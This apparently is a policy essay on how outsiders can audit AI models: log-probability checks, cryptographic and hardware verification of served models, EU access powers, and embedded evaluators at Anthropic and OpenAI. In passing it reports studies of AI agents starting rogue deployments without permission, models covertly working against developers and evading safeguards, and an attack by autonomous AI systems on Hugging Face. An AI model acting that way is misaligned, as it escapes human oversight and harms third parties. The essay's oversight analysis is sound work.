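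An auditor can catch crudely fabricated scores using sampled text alone. If the API reports that a token has a probability of 50%, the token should appear in about half of the samples at a temperature of 1. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a true probability of 40% would be obvious. Passing this test shows that the scores match the text, but not which model produced either.

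The most direct check is to rerun a sample of requests on a trusted copy of the model. In *DiFR* (2025), the company states exactly how it produces its answers, including the weights, number format, temperature and the seed for its random choices. Suppose the sampler draws 0.70 and the toy model's probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The sampler picks the second token, because 0.70 lies between 0.665 and 0.910. If a cheaper model gave the first token a probability of 0.72, the sampler would pick the first token instead. The auditor checks whether such mismatches are more frequent than numerical noise would explain.

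Computers round after each step, which always adds some noise. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so even an honest answer may not match exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses this by reproducing a graphics chip's calculations on an ordinary processor.

The auditor only needs to repeat a small sample of requests. If a company substitutes another model for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one substitution. But the weights have to be kept somewhere trustworthy, such as at a government institute or on a machine that the auditor inspects on site.

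Cryptography can remove the need to hand auditors the weights. The company first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string computed from all of them. Changing a single weight would change the string, so the company cannot later claim that it committed to a different model. The commitment doesn't show which model the servers are running, so the company also needs either attested hardware or a proof attached to each answer.

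With hardware attestation, an enclave measures the software and weights it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the commitment. Tinfoil's Modelwrap, which ties a commitment to an enclave's measurement, seems to be one working product, according to the informal survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026). Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a related design in 2025 but called it "just a sketch".

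The company under audit usually controls the machines, which is the weak point of confidential computing. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, points out that NVIDIA says its confidential computing does not protect against "sophisticated physical attacks". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that large models run on many chips, so an auditor may learn little from one chip's report, even if it is trustworthy.

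A cryptographic proof can show, without trusted hardware, that the committed model turned a particular prompt into a particular answer. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. Until recently, these proofs were far too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method is much faster because the company commits to every intermediate result and then reveals only a sample. But this method also reveals some of the weights and can't detect an error outside the sample.

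Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a full proof for a 32-billion-parameter model and compares it with FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic.

| System | Model | Computing time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled checks | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | Reveals some weights and checks only a sample |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Would leak closed weights after about 20,000 proofs |
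| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token window | Checks only one token per proof by default |

A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request and takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that proofs take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across published systems. An audit doesn't require proving every answer, which would be expensive. The company could sign each answer, along with the request and the commitment, when it sends the answer, and later prove only those that the auditor picks at random. At Sable's price, 300 proofs would cost about $19. *AEX* (2026) describes a way to add such signed records to existing APIs, though the signature alone doesn't show which model answered.

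These proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary calculations give different results on different chips. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 agrees with the original on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions, so the proof would be meaningful to customers only if the company served them that version too. Both systems also prove only that the output tokens are correct, not the scores. Sable's proof already covers the calculation of the logits, so extending it to returned scores looks feasible, but this would not help with a closed model until the proof stops leaking weights.

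Most companies can't offer auditors any of this yet. According to noze, they can show only a log in production, and logging is off by default on Amazon's Bedrock service.

### One log-probability per token as a minimum standard

Kim and Lee propose the much simpler rule that APIs return at least one log-probability per token. In their experiments, this was the minimum needed to screen for descendants of a known model. The model calculates this number anyway, so providing it takes almost no extra computation.

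The rule would help some audits a lot and others hardly at all, depending largely on whether it covers only the tokens the model generates or also those in text the auditor supplies. Liao and colleagues, who audited agents, and Ogawa and colleagues, who reconstructed family trees, both needed scores for text they supplied.

| What the auditor wants to know | Scores of generated tokens only | Scores of supplied text as well |
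|---|---|---|
| Does the model descend from a known one? | Screening only | Stronger tests, if training data is available |
| Has the endpoint changed? | Probably, if the change is not too small | Yes |
| Which evidence influenced an agent? | Only while its answer stays the same | Yes |
| Has the model memorised a passage? | Only if it generates the passage | Yes |
| How likely is a specific harmful sentence? | Only if it appears | Yes |
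| What hidden instructions is it following? | No | Little |

The entry on changes is an extrapolation, since Chauvin and colleagues tested their monitoring method with up to 20 scores per token. There is a strong case for some check of this kind. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, they argue that small changes are acceptable but that companies should disclose them. A score in every reply would help outsiders see whether companies do so.

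Tests that use only text, like the one in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, can also screen descendants, so the rule's main benefit there may be that auditors need fewer requests. When Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated probabilities from text instead of using scores, they took up to 16 samples for each of three million passages, or as many as 48 million requests.

Extending the rule to supplied text would make it much more useful and add a modest risk. Someone could then request the score of any token after any prompt, but only one score at a time. Measuring a width of 4,096 would therefore take about 17 million requests, or more than four years at 10,000 a day.

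A rule would also have to specify how it applies to reasoning models. If a company could comply by returning scores only with reasoning switched off, as OpenAI does for some models, auditors would miss the normal mode, in which the model reasons before answering. Scores for the visible answer in that mode would be better, but an auditor who couldn't see the hidden reasoning couldn't tell whether a shift in the scores came from a changed model or a different chain of thought.

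## What access do laws, standards and companies give auditors?

European regulators can demand almost any kind of access to a general-purpose AI model, including its weights. Since September 2026, a few evaluation groups have negotiated places inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Everyone else gets whatever the public API returns, which for many of the strongest models is text without scores.

### The EU's power to demand access

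Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the information the office has already gathered isn't enough. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, the Commission may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing (European Commission, *Article 92*, text as of July 27, 2026).

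*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, lists what this access can include. The European Commission can ask for APIs, source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for all the access the company's own employees have, and for access they don't have.

The list doesn't mention logits or log-probabilities, but an evaluator with the weights can compute all of them. The Commission must also specify the technical means of access in each request, so it could ask for an API that returns every score. In some cases it may have to accept that instead of the weights, because the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. For example, checking whether an endpoint has changed would hardly justify a demand for the weights.

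The Commission may also set minimum speeds and volumes, so rate limits need not slow an audit that requires many scores. It may order the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Without logs, the company can't study the test questions afterwards, but it might still recognise the Commission's account and serve it a better-behaved model.

An outside auditor can benefit from these powers only if the Commission appoints them as an independent expert. When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but it doesn't have to reject experts who have them. Still, the groups that know the frontier companies best tend to have recently signed agreements with them. Appointed experts must also keep what they see confidential, so the public may learn the Commission's conclusion without most of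 the evidence.

The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

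### What "appropriate" access means

Most evaluations happen without an order from a regulator. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't say what this involves in practice. It is more specific about time, with at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week.

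To make the term more concrete, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026 and matched each to one meaning of "appropriate".

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "appropriate" | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Text, including written reasoning, from several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off | Also log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, and the filters' responses | Also full logits, activations, gradients, and fine-tuning with a custom objective |
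| Information about internal tests | Brief statements about the results | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

On this reading, a company can provide the minimum access without returning any scores. Charnock and colleagues cite no provision of the Code that requires scores, though they warn that following best practice isn't always enough to comply. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies and unlikely to pose significant security risks.

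The precedent cited for treating log-probabilities as state of the art is access that OpenAI gave in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra no longer returns log-probabilities to ordinary customers. If the standard depends on what companies currently do, companies can lower it by withdrawing features.

The levels also don't specify how many tokens get a score or whether auditors can score text they supply, the details that matter most for score-based audits. A company could therefore return one log-probability per generated token and still claim to meet that part of AL2. The levels do distinguish between log-probabilities, which AL2 includes, and full logits, which only AL3 includes. That distinction matters much less, because over the whole vocabulary the two differ by just one unknown constant per step.

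AEF-1, a voluntary standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", according to Charnock and colleagues. The access required therefore depends on what the auditor is evaluating. An auditor who wants to know how likely a model is to reproduce a book would need scores for supplied text, while one who tests how it answers dangerous requests may need only its answers. The standard also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, existing internal test results and information about training, and letting them fine-tune the model if customers can. The requirement for sufficient access is more useful than a fixed list, but a company and an evaluator could disagree about what is sufficient.

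### The turn to embedded evaluators

Some questions concern the company more than any one model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, used models and information shared by several companies to assess whether the companies' internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Testing a public API can answer only part of that question, because the answer also depends on how each company monitors its agents.

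In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for putting independent evaluators inside the companies. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic pledged to do this and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on September 12. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he made the promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

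Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, since a company can partner with an auditor and still show them very little.

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations set out what they would consider a credible way to embed evaluators in a company, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want embedded evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including the same data, tools and offices, and private conversations with staff. The company should embed several organisations that it doesn't own or have other significant business with, and should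 not retaliate against them for unflattering findings. It could redact reports only temporarily, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

The signatories include Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box audits, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They signed in a personal capacity. Apollo Research had already called for access to activations and fine-tuning, and it also argues that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators. Several signatories have an interest in the outcome because they work for groups that could win such placements, including Transluce and METR. But the conditions would constrain those groups, for example by ruling out payments that depend on their findings.

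OpenAI published its own expectations for safety assessors four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they consist of four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It said it can't publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Evaluators would see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

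METR's six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the team's access to tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk team. It adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

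METR had already been working inside Anthropic on another assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment beyond free use of the models.

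External auditors wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They were very unsure about both figures, and would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. They could not have answered this question from output scores alone, because it also required data on Anthropic's computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

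The public saw little of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, but a right to redact anything non-public is much broader than the open letter's signatories would allow.

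### What the withheld information changed

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August 2026 risk report, not on the deeper access that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made small edits in response to Anthropic's comments, but their conclusions didn't change during the publication process.

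Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Seeing examples withheld from the public version did not change their best guess, but it did make them think that Anthropic's monitoring, one reason to believe the risk was low, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

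If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm, it may rise with the next, stronger model. That is less of a worry if the risk is low because the monitoring works.

The second case concerns how much AI speeds up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, though still substantial. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

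The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But using the private report and other internal data, METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

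A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. On December 4, Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined because the missing information was highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the report but doesn't prevent Anthropic from sharing it confidentially. Byrne asked for a copy by December 11.

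Byrne has the better argument. METR's staff read the material under a confidentiality arrangement, so Anthropic has already accepted that outsiders can see it safely. A committee of politicians may be more likely to leak than a small team of evaluators, but Anthropic could limit that risk by letting a few members read the report in a secure room.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

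| Assessor | What it will study | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Training runs and alignment | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints it can sample from, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
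| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |

The assessments also differ in length. Apollo's team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks from early December. Both periods are longer than the Code's 20 business days. This is progress, because as of January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had exceeded 20 days.

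Auditors who work inside a company can't assume they will get output scores. Transluce's terms with OpenAI mention raw reasoning and transcripts but not log-probabilities. Transluce may use some of its own tools on the models and ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so outsiders would find out if OpenAI refused a request for scores.

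Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. OpenAI may well keep its most capable models internal for months, so the public could miss the most important findings. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gives some protection against OpenAI's managers hiding bad findings.

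Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction on publishing conversations would weaken the kind of evidence that is hardest to get from documents, such as an engineer's remark that a monitoring system often fails. If OpenAI didn't confirm the remark, Apollo would have to find the failures in the data, assuming its access covers them.

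Goodfire plans to publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI. The work may be valuable, but it isn't much of an independent audit if the main reader is the company being examined.

### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious concern might reasonably decide not to contact them.

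OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, a member of OpenAI's safety staff, wrote that the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

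Both descriptions can be accurate, because access to training checkpoints and monitoring records is far more than most outside evaluators have had but much less than Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme, but notes that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House Accord and doesn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

The narrow scope may already be causing problems. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. An inconclusive report would still be useful if it identified the missing data that prevented a conclusion, and Apollo has negotiated the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work. A report that finds no problems but doesn't disclose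 what the evaluator was allowed to examine would be more worrying than an inconclusive one.

### Who is still outside

EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The main weakness of embedded work is that it is hard to repeat. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, and outsiders can't repeat it because the evidence is confidential. If METR made a mistake in its analysis, probably only Anthropic's staff could find it.

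Score-based tests reveal almost nothing about a company's internal practices, but anyone with an account can repeat them if the API returns scores. A hundred universities could each run the hourly check for changes and compare results, and no company could negotiate the scope of those checks or redact the findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI have together named six organisations as current or planned embedded evaluators. Researchers at other organisations who want to examine Claude or GPT-6 Astra have only ordinary accounts, without log-probabilities, unless they get into one of the companies' programmes for outside researchers. The EU's new powers don't give them more access unless the Commission appoints them.

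The open letter's signatories recognise this gap. They describe embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight and also ask companies to give independent researchers broader access. Returning log-probabilities from the flagship models would be one of the easier ways to do that.
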